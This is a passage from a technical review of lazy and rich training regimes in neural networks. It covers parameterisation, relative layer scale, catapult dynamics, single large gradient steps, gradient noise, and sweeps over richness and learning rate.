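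Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradients, so a hidden layer that sums over N inputs needs a learning rate of order 1/N in both parameterisations. At that rate, its activations keep changing at any width. The embedding layer looks up a vector instead of summing over N terms, so a learning rate of order 1/N is needlessly slow for it. Yang and Hu's result that the standard parameterisation freezes features applies to plain gradient descent and does not carry over to these models, which are trained with Adam.

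### Comparing networks of different widths

Suppose networks of width 256 and 4,096 are trained with squared loss and plain gradient descent, and the wider one has a higher test error. In the NTK parameterisation with α = 1, the wider network is also four times lazier. In the standard parameterisation, the largest stable learning rate falls about 16-fold. Keeping the rate that worked at width 256 may make the wider network diverge, while lowering it makes the features move less. The comparison comes close to changing the width alone only in muP. *LpWM* (2026), a study of networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, used muP for this reason, although the learning rate did not transfer in every case.

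A paper that reports "wider networks generalise worse" or "wide networks behave like kernels" therefore needs to give the parameterisation, along with the loss and the optimiser. At a single width, the parameterisation's name is much less informative, because constants can absorb any power of N. For example, a network of width 1,024 in the NTK parameterisation with α = 1/32 and a learning rate 1,024 times larger is a muP network with a richness γ of 1. muP keeps γ the same across widths but doesn't set its value, so a comparison at a badly chosen γ can still make feature learning look worse than it is.

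## Initial weights that differ between layers: Kunin, Dominé and colleagues

The parameterisations that Yang and Hu compared give each layer its own weight size and learning rate, both of which depend on the width. An experimenter can also change the balance between layers at a single width, on purpose or by accident. The overall scale of the initial weights is the size of the product of the layers' weights, which sets the size of the initial output. Their relative scale is the difference in weight size between layers. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the output and the overall scale unchanged but changes the relative scale, which alone can move the network between the lazy and rich regimes.

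### A difference that training preserves

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the smallest network that has both scales. It has one hidden unit and no activation function:

f(x) = a (w · x)

Here w is the vector of input weights and a is the output weight. Let η_w and η_a be their learning rates, and let ρ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product β = aw. Under gradient flow,

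da/dt = −η_a (w · ρ) and dw/dt = −η_w a ρ.

Now take the quantity

δ = η_w a² − η_a‖w‖².

The rate of change of δ is −2η_wη_a a(w · ρ) + 2η_aη_w a(w · ρ), which is zero, so δ keeps its initial value throughout training. Kunin and colleagues use δ to measure relative scale. They call a network upstream if δ is positive, because a large output weight produces large gradients for the earlier layer, which then learns faster. They call it downstream if δ is negative and balanced if δ is zero.

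With a single input fixed at 1 and both learning rates at 1, the tangent kernel is a² + w², which equals √(δ² + 4β²). Only β changes during training, so the kernel hardly changes if δ is much larger than the target. The table shows three versions of this model, all with an initial output of 0.01 and a target of 1.

| Initial a | Initial w | δ | Kernel at the start | Kernel at the solution | Kernel change |
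|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 2 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 100.02 | 0.0002 |

A small initial output therefore doesn't guarantee rich training. Shrinking all the weights helps only if they shrink enough. Dividing both weights in the last row by 5 cuts the initial output to 0.0004, but the kernel still changes by only 12%, because δ is then 4, which is large compared with the target of 1.

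### Linear networks with more inputs

With several inputs, w can also point in the wrong direction. For whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance), Kunin and colleagues derived exact formulas for the length of β and its angle to the target.

In a strongly upstream network, w turns towards the target very quickly and a barely moves. The term a²(x · x′) dominates the kernel and stays constant, so training is lazy even though w has fully aligned with the target. In a balanced network with small weights, w first turns towards the target while the output is still close to zero, and then both weights grow. The kernel changes in both shape and size, so training is rich.

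A strongly downstream network has a large w that turns very slowly. The output weight quickly reaches the best fit available along the initial direction of w, while the kernel stays constant. Later, w turns towards the target and the kernel changes. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime. The turning speed is proportional to 1/|δ|, so doubling the imbalance doubles the delay. An experiment that stops during the first phase would record a lazy network with a poor fit.

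The regime need not affect generalisation in this model. When many solutions fit the data and the initial product is very small, upstream and balanced networks reach essentially the same solution, the one with the smallest coefficients.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved linear networks with whole layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and several outputs. They assume whitened inputs, a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, and initial weights that satisfy

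W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI,

where I is the identity matrix. This difference also stays constant under gradient flow, and λ has the same sign convention as δ. If the initial weights line up with the task, the target splits into components that the network learns independently. Suppose a component has strength s and starts at s₀. In a balanced network, the fraction of the distance covered by time t is

(e^(2st) − 1) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/s₀),

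with time in units of one over the learning rate. For large positive or negative λ it is 1 − e^(−|λ|t), which does not depend on s. With s₀ = 0.001, the balanced network is halfway to a component of strength 1 at t = 3.5 and halfway to one of strength 0.1 at t = 23. At λ = 10, the network is halfway to both at about t = 0.07. Two such networks that stop at t = 10 will have learned different things, even though both would reach the same solution eventually.

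Dominé and colleagues also found that the layer with the smaller weights aligns with the task even in the lazy regime. The larger layer stays close to a multiple of the identity and dominates the kernel, so the kernel may barely change even though a hidden layer has learned the structure of the task. In a transfer test, they taught trained networks a new property of one item and checked whether the networks extended it to related items. Networks with positive λ did, and did so better as λ grew, while those with negative λ did not.

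### Why the direction matters for ReLU networks

The contribution of a ReLU unit to the tangent kernel for x and x′ is

a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′) if the unit is on for both inputs, and zero otherwise.

In a linear network, a large constant a² freezes the kernel. In a ReLU network, the kernel can still change, because turning w changes which inputs switch the unit on. A w of length 0.01 that moves 0.01 sideways turns by 45 degrees, while a w of length 1 that moves the same distance turns by about 0.6 degrees. An upstream network, with small w and large a, can therefore change which inputs switch its units on early in training, while its weights move very little. Kunin and colleagues call this rapid rich learning, and the units turn faster when the initial product is smaller.

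In a downstream ReLU network, w is so long that its direction barely changes, so the units keep their on–off patterns and training mostly adjusts the output weights. This is close to a kernel method with random features. If there are too few units to fit the data this way, a delayed rich phase follows.

### A sweep over both scales

Kunin and colleagues tested this on the teacher–student task of Chizat and colleagues, who had varied only the overall scale of the student's weights. They kept its 100 input dimensions, its training set size and the sizes of both networks. Each student unit started with an output weight of size sτ and an input weight vector of length τ/s. The overall scale τ ranged from 0.1 to 2, and they chose s to give values of δ from −1 to 1. They averaged over 16 random seeds, each with its own teacher and training data.

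Kunin, Dominé and colleagues measured the kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the initial and current kernel matrices. Unlike the kernel change, it stays at zero if every entry of the kernel matrix doubles.

Training was lazy at large τ, while at small τ the outcome depended on δ. The lowest test loss came from small τ and large positive δ, where the kernel moved far from its starting point. With equally small τ but negative δ, networks started out lazy, and their weights had to move much further to fit the data. In a two-dimensional version with τ = 0.1, the units lined up with the teacher's at δ = 1 but not at δ = −1.

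The learning rate was 0.005/τ² at every δ, so the speed of learning still varied with δ. At τ = 0.1, a² + ‖w‖² starts at 0.02 in a balanced unit and at about 1 when δ is 1 or −1. Kunin and colleagues reran the sweep for ten times as long and found that test loss and kernel distance hardly changed, so too little training is unlikely to explain the result. The target still favours feature learning, as in the original experiment.

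### Images, hierarchies and modular arithmetic

The results on less artificial tasks are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Kunin and colleagues trained a small ResNet with unusually large first-layer filters (15 by 15 pixels) and divided the initial filter weights by various factors. This changed how smooth the learned filters were and how much they resembled edge detectors. But all the networks reached comparable training and test accuracy, so the change in features brought no clear benefit.

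The benefit was clearer on an artificial classification task in which each class consists of patterns built from smaller patterns. A fully connected network with three hidden layers needed fewer examples when the initial weights were smaller in its first layer and correspondingly larger in its last. However, every version used an initial learning rate of 6.4, so part of the gain may come from that rate suiting some versions better than others.

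The last task was modular arithmetic, in which a network learns sums that wrap around like hours on a clock. Kunin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and shrank only its initial embedding weights, which make up less than 6% of its parameters. The network then needed significantly fewer steps to reach 99% accuracy on held-out sums. They also varied the output scale, and the fastest runs combined rich training with unbalanced weights.

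### Learning rates for individual layers

Giving layers different learning rates has the same effect as changing their relative scale. With plain gradient descent, a 100-fold higher learning rate for the first layer is equivalent to dividing that layer's initial weights by 10 and multiplying its output by a fixed factor of 10. The rates also appear in δ. With a = 0.1, w = 0.1 and both rates at 1, δ is zero. Raising η_w to 100 increases δ to 0.99, which turns the balanced network into an upstream one.

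A layer-wise schedule can also change the overall speed of training, which makes its benefits hard to interpret. Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, compared layer-wise and uniform schedules in six image architectures. Changes in test accuracy and training loss had a correlation of −0.996, so in short runs the schedules mostly helped or hurt by changing how far training progressed. When they raised the untuned base rate tenfold, a published schedule beat the uniform one in five architectures instead of two.

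The best balance can also depend on when training stops. Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, computed the exact test loss of two-layer linear networks with the sum of the two learning rates held fixed. Unequal rates gave the lowest loss after one step, but after two steps equal rates were locally optimal if the network was wide enough.

Initial weights and layer-wise learning rates also interact in language model fine-tuning. LoRA, a common method, freezes the pretrained weights and adds to them the product of two thin trainable matrices, A and B. A starts random and B starts at zero. Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, found that a higher learning rate for B can speed up adaptation but also amplifies the noise from the random A, which can make training collapse. Starting A at a smaller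 scale substantially widened the range of stable rates.

All the exact results above assume infinitely small steps. In the model with one input and equal rates, a finite step multiplies δ by 1 − (ηρ)², so large steps gradually balance the layers. Large steps can also balance deep linear networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), however, reports that the layers of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 were most balanced at a learning rate of 0.01 and less balanced at higher or lower rates.

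### Scales left over from pretraining

In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from earlier training, and their scales depend on how that training began. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed this in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, using a linear model similar to Woodworth and colleagues' model. Each coefficient is a difference of two products, v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻, where the w's are first-layer weights and the v's are output weights. After pretraining, the researchers add the two first-layer weights, use the sum as the first-layer weight in both products, and reset the output weights to a chosen size g.

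Let w₀ and v₀ be the weights before pretraining, c = w₀² + v₀² the overall scale and β the pretrained coefficient. Fine-tuning then starts with the scale

2w₀²(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + g²

for that coefficient, and a larger value makes it lazier. If c is small and g is zero, this is about 2(w₀²/c)|β|. With equal layers it is |β|, and if the first layer supplies 1% of c it is only 0.02|β|. The relative scale therefore matters for fine-tuning, although in this model it has no effect on the pretraining solution. It separates four cases, which favour different tasks.

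| Fine-tuning | Initial weights that lead to it | Works best when the new task uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, ignores pretraining | First layer much smaller than the output layer | Different inputs from the old task |
| Lazy, reuses pretrained features | Small overall scale, larger first layer | The same inputs |
| Rich, reuses pretrained features | Small overall scale, intermediate balance | A subset of the old inputs |
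| Lazy, ignores pretraining | Large overall scale, or large reset output weights | None of the three cases above |

The effect of the relative scale in this model depends on the step that adds the two first-layer weights. If they start near zero, pretraining makes them almost equal in size but opposite in sign, so they nearly cancel when added. Ordinary networks don't have this step, so applying the theory to them requires separate evidence.

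Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. They multiplied the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network by a factor κ, and trained to a fixed loss in both phases. Values of κ below 1 improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though the values did not rank in a consistent order. The gain persisted with Adam, with a 60/40 split of the classes and with house-number images as the new task.

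I don't think this experiment isolates the effect of relative scale. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before it by κ leaves the output unchanged. The scaling does change the gradients, and with plain gradient descent this has the same effect as multiplying those layers' learning rate by 1/κ², a 100-fold increase at κ = 0.1. Separating the effect of relative scale from that of the learning rate would take a learning-rate search at each κ.

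## Changing only the learning rate: the catapult effect and the single large step

The learning rate can determine whether a trained network looks like a kernel method, even though it doesn't affect the network's starting point as the output scale, the width and the balance between layers do. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained a network with 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,500 units several times from identical initial weights. The 2,000 training examples had noisy labels that depended mainly on a single direction in the input.

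| Training | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 |
| Exact predictor with the initial tangent kernel | none | 0.319 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the eigenvalue distributions of the weight and kernel matrices barely changed during training, as expected of a lazy network. At a rate of 22, one eigenvalue separated from the rest, and its eigenvector aligned with the direction that determines the labels. An experimenter who tried only 0.1 would conclude that this network is lazy and performs worse than its own kernel.

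Comparing the two runs of stochastic gradient descent gives an estimated benefit of feature learning of 0.131. Comparing the better run with the exact kernel predictor gives 0.081, because the slow run had not matched the kernel solution. Even 0.081 may be too high, since the kernel predictor fits the noisy labels exactly and a ridge term might have lowered its error.

### Three ranges of learning rate

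A model that Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, solved exactly explains how large steps take a network out of the lazy regime. It has N hidden units, no activation function and a single training example with input 1 and target 0. The output is

f = (u₁v₁ + … + u_Nv_N) / √N,

and the loss is f²/2. The tangent kernel for the training example is a single number,

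λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) / N,

which equals the sharpness once the network fits the example. Putting one step of gradient descent on u and v into these two definitions gives

f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/N) f

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/N)(ηλ − 4),

where η is the learning rate. Both f and λ start at order 1, so the terms containing f²/N are tiny in a wide network. At first, each step simply multiplies the output by 1 − ηλ₀, where λ₀ is the initial kernel.

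If η is below 2/λ₀, this factor lies between −1 and 1. The output shrinks to zero before λ has changed noticeably, and training is lazy.

If η lies between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the factor is below −1, so the output flips sign and grows at every step. A linearised network would diverge. In the real network, f² eventually becomes comparable to N, and the change in λ given by the second equation is no longer negligible. Since ηλ is below 4, the last bracket in that equation is negative and λ falls. Once ηλ drops below 2, the output shrinks and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because the network is thrown out of a sharp region of the loss and lands in a flatter one.

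Above 4/λ₀ the bracket is positive, so λ grows along with the output and training diverges.

With N = 1,000, λ₀ = 2 and an initial output of 1, the two boundaries are at learning rates of 1 and 2. At a rate of 0.75, the output halves in size at each step and λ falls by about 0.1% in total. At 2.5, training diverges. The table shows the same network trained at a rate of 1.5.

| Step | Output | Loss | Tangent kernel λ |
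|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The kernel change is about 0.001 at a learning rate of 0.75 and 0.94 at 1.5, although the richness γ is 0.03 in both runs. Extra width does little to prevent the large change. With a million units instead of a thousand, the output has to grow about 32 times larger before the kernel changes noticeably, but it roughly doubles at every step, so this takes only five more steps. The boundary at 2/λ₀ even becomes sharper with width, and the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compare it to a phase transition.

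The model can't show whether a catapult improves generalisation. Its tangent kernel for inputs x and x′ is λxx′, so a catapult only rescales the kernel, and a kernel method would make the same predictions before and after. Lewkowycz and colleagues also analysed a version with many inputs and examples. The boundaries are the same in that version, with λ now the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by the number of examples.

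### Catapults in image classifiers

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the boundaries on ordinary networks, using squared loss and no momentum. For a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on MNIST, the threshold 2/λ₀ was 6.25. At learning rates below the threshold, λ stayed constant early in training. At higher rates, the loss rose and fell again in fewer than ten steps while λ dropped below 2/η. A Wide ResNet behaved similarly on CIFAR-10.

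ReLU networks trained successfully at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, compared with the model's predicted limit of 4/λ₀. The largest usable rate for a ReLU network is therefore about six times the largest rate at which its linearisation is stable. Tanh networks came closer to the predicted limit.

The test accuracy comparisons used the same initial weights for every learning rate. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 MNIST digits until it classified all of them correctly or reached a time limit, had its highest test accuracy at a learning rate above 2/λ₀ and close to 12/λ₀. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on how training length was matched across learning rates.

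| Network on CIFAR-10 | Same number of steps | Same steps × learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Best above 2/λ₀, near the maximum | Flat up to the maximum |
| Wide ResNet | Best above 2/λ₀, near the maximum | Best above 2/λ₀ |

Giving every network the same number of steps favours large learning rates, because a network with a tiny rate barely changes. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore also matched the product of learning rate and number of steps, which they call physical time. At the convolutional network's threshold learning rate of about 0.0001, 437,000 steps amount to 44 units of physical time, while the matched runs trained for 475. When all the runs trained for the same physical time, the advantage of the large rates disappeared.

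The Wide ResNet result is better evidence that large steps help generalisation. At equal physical time, the small-rate runs had higher training accuracy, so undertraining does not explain their lower test accuracy. Lewkowycz and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to the same final value in every run, so that the gradient noise was equal at the end. The large-rate runs still had more noise until then, and stronger weight decay reduced their advantage. Each comparison used only one set of initial weights.

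A catapult can end within ten steps, after which the network may be lazy again. In the MNIST network with one hidden layer, a linearisation taken at step 10 matched the full network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀. An experimenter who measures kernel change from the end of the first epoch would therefore miss the change that occurred during the catapult.

The threshold also depends on the optimiser. With momentum of 0.9, the tangent kernel of a ReLU network changed strongly at a learning rate of about a tenth of 2/λ₀. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports that, under logistic loss, catapults depend on whether a linear rule can separate the classes. It also reports that linear networks generalised best in the catapult range, without mini-batch noise.

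### Repeated catapults

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, trained networks on 128 CIFAR-10 images to see which part of the loss grows during a catapult. They split the loss into a part along the top five eigenvectors of the tangent kernel and a remainder. Only the first part spiked, while the remainder kept falling almost steadily. This explains why the loss recovers so quickly.

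Each catapult lowers the largest eigenvalue of the kernel and so raises the learning rate needed to trigger the next one. By increasing the learning rate in stages, Zhu and colleagues triggered several catapults in a row and reached rates that would have made the network diverge at the start. Test performance improved with the number of catapults.

To test whether the features had become more useful, they computed which input directions change the prediction most and compared them with those of the true function. On an artificial task, reducing the batch size from 2,000 (all the data) to 5 raised this alignment from 0.81 to 0.95 and cut the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42. Smaller batches caused more catapults, but they also add other kinds of noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of catapults. For image datasets, the true function is unknown, so they used a strong trained model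 in its place.

With mini-batches, chance can decide whether a catapult happens. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed the model of Lewkowycz and colleagues with several training inputs sᵢ, drawing one at a time. Each draw multiplies the output by 1 − ηλsᵢ², so the outcome depends on the average of

log |1 − ηλsᵢ²|

over the training inputs. If this average is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If it is negative but the factor exceeds 1 in size for some inputs, a spike requires an unlucky sequence of draws. Its probability falls only as a power of the width, and in one of their examples it is still about 25% at a width of 10¹². Gess and Heydecker proved that, apart from exponentially unlikely events, large spikes are the only way out of the lazy regime in this model. Two runs with the same initial weights and learning rate can therefore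 end up in different regimes because they saw the examples in a different order.

### One gradient step on the first layer

A catapult takes several steps and changes every layer, which makes its effect on the features hard to analyse. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied a single gradient step on the first layer of the network

f(x) = [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)] / √N.

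The inputs are Gaussian with dimension d, and the target g(β·x) depends on a single direction β. Each weight vector wᵢ starts with a length of about 1 and each output weight aᵢ at about 1/√N. After the step, Ba and colleagues froze the first layer and fitted the output weights by ridge regression on a second set of n examples. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so poor training of the last layer can't distort the comparison. The analysis lets n, d and N grow in proportion.

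In this setting, neither the network's random initial features, nor its initial tangent kernel, nor any smooth kernel based on distances or inner products can beat the best linear function of the input, whatever the ridge strength or the fixed ratio of n to d. Earlier results suggest that these fixed kernels need on the order of d² examples to do better, or about 260,000 for d = 512.

Ba and colleagues proved that the first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix. All hidden units therefore move in nearly the same direction, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels, and unit i moves in proportion to aᵢ. If g has a linear part, this direction correlates with β.

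| | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Order 1 | Order √N |
| Movement of each weight vector | Order 1/√N | Order 1 |
| The same at N = 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Compared with the initial random features | Better | Better for certain targets |
| Compared with the best linear function | Never better | Better for certain targets |

The difference comes from how the activation function σ responds to the movement. If a hidden unit receives input z before the step, then after a small step it receives z plus a tiny multiple of β·x. σ is almost straight over such a short distance, so each unit gains only a small linear term in β·x. Together, N such terms make the linear part of the target easier to fit, but they contain nothing about its nonlinear part. This improvement holds for any ratio of examples to inputs, though it fades as the network becomes much wider than the input.

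After a large step, the unit computes σ(κβ·x + z), where κ is of order 1, and averaging over many units gives a nonlinear function of β·x. κ varies between units because the aᵢ differ, and ridge regression can give more weight to the units with suitable values. For example, if σ and g are both the error function, averaging over z at κ = √3 reproduces g exactly, and the test error falls as d/n. If both are tanh, the error drops below the limit for fixed kernels once n/d is large enough. Other combinations of σ and g may need more than one step.

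The large step moves the hidden activations as much as maximal-update parameterisation does. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) describes the same transition in terms of the kernel. The step mixes the kernel's eigenfunctions and gives more weight to those aligned with the target, to a degree that depends on how the step size scales.

### One step in a deep linear network

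The advantage that Ba and colleagues found comes from the nonlinear part of the target. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, asked when one step helps if both the network and the target are linear. Let K₀ be the matrix of inner products between training inputs, divided by the input dimension d, and let y be the vector of labels. In an infinitely wide network, one step with learning rate η changes the kernel of the features in layer ℓ from K₀ to

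K₀ + (η²c_ℓ/n²) K₀yyᵀK₀, where c_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6.

The second term has rank one and is aligned with the labels. It grows quickly with depth because c_ℓ rises from 1 in the first layer to 385 in the tenth.

Ridge regression with the new kernel gives the old ridge prediction multiplied by a constant of at least 1, which undoes part of the shrinkage towards zero that ridge regression causes. Without a ridge term the constant is exactly 1. With one, the constant is noticeably above 1 only if η²ℓ³ is of order d, which requires a large learning rate, a deep layer or some of both.

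Whether the rescaling helps depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin gave the inputs extra variance s along one direction. Let ρ be the alignment of the target with that direction, σ² the variance of the label noise, and ψ = n/d, which is below 1. They proved that one step can beat every ridge predictor on the original inputs if the signal-to-noise ratio ρ²/σ² satisfies

(1 + sψ)² / [s(1 + s)(1 − ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + sψ)³ / [s(1 + s)(1 − ψ)³].

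With one example for every five input dimensions (ψ = 0.2), this window runs from 1.1 to 1.7 at s = 1, from 0.13 to 0.48 at s = 10 and from 0.07 to 1.8 at s = 100. The condition is sufficient, so an advantage may also exist outside the window. If no direction has extra variance, or if the direction with extra variance is unrelated to the target, no learning rate beats a well-tuned ridge predictor.

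This comparison with ridge regression is fair, but it uses a weak kernel baseline. The learned predictor is the original one times a constant, so a ridge predictor with an adjustable overall factor would do at least as well. The gain comes from better-calibrated shrinkage, which is also possible without training any features.

### Learning rate and gradient noise

A larger learning rate also makes mini-batch training noisier. For small batches, training depends mainly on the noise level T, which Sclocchi and colleagues define as the learning rate divided by the batch size. A rate of 0.1 with batches of 16 is therefore about as noisy as a rate of 0.4 with batches of 64.

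The effect of noise on test error depends on the architecture and the amount of data as well as the regime. In a very lazy fully connected network on MNIST, increasing the noise first raised the test error slightly, then lowered it just before training became unstable. With 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, noise only made the lazy convolutional network worse, but with more images its test error followed the same pattern. Sclocchi and colleagues could not explain why.

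Flat minima can't explain these results, though they are the usual explanation for the benefit of noise and the one Lewkowycz and colleagues build on. The hinge loss is exactly zero at the end of training, so every solution is equally flat. Sclocchi and colleagues suggest that noise pushes the weights in directions unrelated to the labels. The useful weights must then grow too, or the network will misclassify examples near the boundary between the classes.

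They checked this with a linear classifier on 128 inputs, where only the first input determines the label. The weight on that input and the weights on the others all grew in proportion to T. More noise therefore made the weights larger without improving their direction, whereas more data improved it. A linear classifier is always lazy, so this test supports the account of how weights grow but not any claim about features.

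This growth happens late in training. In the lazy networks, the number of steps needed to fit all the data rose roughly as the number of images to the power 1.3, so ten times as many images took about 20 times as many steps. A run with a fixed number of epochs may therefore stop before the noise has had its full effect. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that in deep linear networks, noise mainly changes how long each component of the target takes to learn, without changing the order in which the components are learned.

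### A learning rate for each side

The theory of the tangent kernel requires a small learning rate, and a wide network with an output scale of 1 stays close to its kernel at such a rate. An experiment that uses only small rates will therefore understate the benefit of feature learning. The run at a learning rate of 0.1 by Wang and colleagues is an extreme case, and larger rates also improved most of the finite networks in the comparison with exact kernels by Jaehoon Lee and colleagues.

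Using the same learning rate for a network and its linearised version can cause the opposite error. Suppose a ReLU network does best at 8/λ₀, and an experimenter trains its linearised version at that rate. Each step then multiplies the linearised network's error along the kernel's top eigenvector by −7, and training diverges. If the rate were only slightly unstable and the run short, the linearised network might just seem to learn poorly, and the experimenter would attribute the difference to feature learning. Training both at 1/λ₀ avoids this, but the ReLU network then runs at an eighth of its best rate and covers an eighth of the physical time in the same number of steps.

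The remedy is to tune the learning rate separately for the lazy and rich networks, with an exact kernel predictor as a third reference. However, the tuned rich network may have catapulted, in which case its lead comes from large steps as well as a larger γ. Separating the two effects requires varying both the learning rate and γ.

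## Sweeping richness and learning rate together: Atanasov, Meterez, Simon and Pehlevan

Atanasov and colleagues (2024) swept the richness γ and the learning rate together to find which learning rate suits each value of γ and how well a network performs at each γ with a suitable rate.

### The design

They trained convolutional networks, ResNets, fully connected networks with two to four weight matrices, and vision transformers, which process image patches much as a language model processes words. Every network used maximal-update parameterisation (muP), so its width did not affect its richness. They centred each network's output and divided it by γ.

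The grid had 21 values of γ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. At each value, the team started with a learning rate of at least 10¹⁰, lowered it until training converged, and then tried several lower rates. A full grid for a small network required about 150 runs. On the easiest dataset each run lasted about 15 seconds, so the grid took less than 40 minutes on one GPU.

All of the training was online, with fresh data at every step and a fixed number of steps. This takes a lot of images, so the team used a million digits that a generative model had produced from MNIST, and CIFAR-5M for photographs. They tested on the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. TinyImageNet has only 100,000 training images, so they rotated and cropped these at random, which makes the training online only in a loose sense.

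A network that never sees the same image twice can't memorise its training set, and its training loss is also an estimate of its test loss. Its final error depends on how much it has learned in the steps available. Online training therefore removes overfitting, one possible drawback of feature learning, from the comparison.

### The best learning rate at each richness

Atanasov and colleagues explain their results with a model that has L layers of one weight each. All the weights start at 1 and stay equal, so one number w describes them all. The output is

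f = (w^L − 1)/γ

and the target is 1. Training succeeds when w^L = 1 + γ, so each weight ends at (1 + γ)^(1/L). In a lazy network that is barely above 1. In a very rich network it is about γ^(1/L).

The derivative of the output with respect to a single weight is w^(L−1)/γ. Squaring this and adding up the L weights gives the sharpness at the solution:

L w^(2L−2) / γ²

For a lazy network w is about 1, so the sharpness is L/γ². For a very rich network w is about γ^(1/L), and the powers combine to L γ^(−2/L). The largest stable rate is 2 divided by the sharpness, so it scales as

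γ² when γ is much less than 1, and γ^(2/L) when γ is much greater than 1.

The exponent on the rich side is smaller because the kernel grows along with the weights, as it did in the two-weight model.

Under the scaling rule with L = 4, the learning rate must fall 10,000-fold when γ goes from 1 to 0.01 but may rise only 10-fold when γ goes from 1 to 100. The table gives the exact values for the model.

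| Richness γ | Each weight at the solution | Factor by which the kernel grows | Largest stable learning rate | Steps to get halfway to the target, at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.002 | 1.015 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1,015 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 50 | about 200 |

From γ = 1, the rates in the table fall about 3,600-fold on the lazy side and rise about 28-fold on the rich side. These changes don't follow the power laws exactly because γ = 1 lies between the two regimes. On the rich side, the increase depends strongly on depth, and the scaling rule allows a 100-fold higher rate at γ = 100 than at γ = 1 with two weight matrices but only a 2.3-fold higher rate with 11.

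Full-sized networks followed the same rule. The map of final accuracy over γ and learning rate had the same shape for every architecture and changed only with the loss function. In fully connected and convolutional networks, the final sharpness scaled as γ⁻² on the lazy side and as γ^(−2/L) on the rich side, and the weights moved by an amount proportional to γ^(1/L). The team also tried other exponents for the learning rate on the rich side. With a rate proportional to γ^(3/L), training diverged for γ above 10,000. With γ^(2/(L+1)), it converged to a higher loss than with γ^(2/L).

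Warming up the learning rate and then decaying it, as most practitioners do, did not change the pattern. The exception was very deep ResNets in plain muP, where the largest usable learning rate for very rich networks grew in proportion to γ. Dividing each residual block's output by the square root of the depth restored the same pattern across depths.

### Cross-entropy loss and Adam

With squared loss, lazy networks diverge at learning rates not far above the γ² limit. With cross-entropy loss they converge at rates up to order γ, after an initial spike in the loss called a catapult. At γ = 0.01, the rates that cause catapults span about a factor of 100.

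This can spoil a lazy baseline. Suppose an experimenter sets γ to 0.01, uses cross-entropy loss and picks the learning rate with the best validation accuracy. If that rate lies in the band, the kernel changes during the catapult, so the "lazy" network has learned features. Measuring the kernel change would reveal this.

Adam needs different exponents because the size of its steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Each weight has to move by about γ in the lazy regime and about γ^(1/L) in the very rich regime, so the learning rate should scale the same way. For L = 4, the rate should be 100 times lower at γ = 0.01 than at γ = 1, and 3 times higher at γ = 100. Atanasov and colleagues derived this for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, and also mapped a convolutional network trained with Adam itself. Using the rule for plain gradient descent with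 Adam would set the rate at γ = 0.01 100 times too low, and the lazy network would hardly train.

### The fewest steps that will do

The learning rate η also has a lower limit, which depends on the number of training steps T. A lazy network reduces its error by a fraction of order η/γ² per step, so it needs η of at least about γ²/T to learn in T steps.

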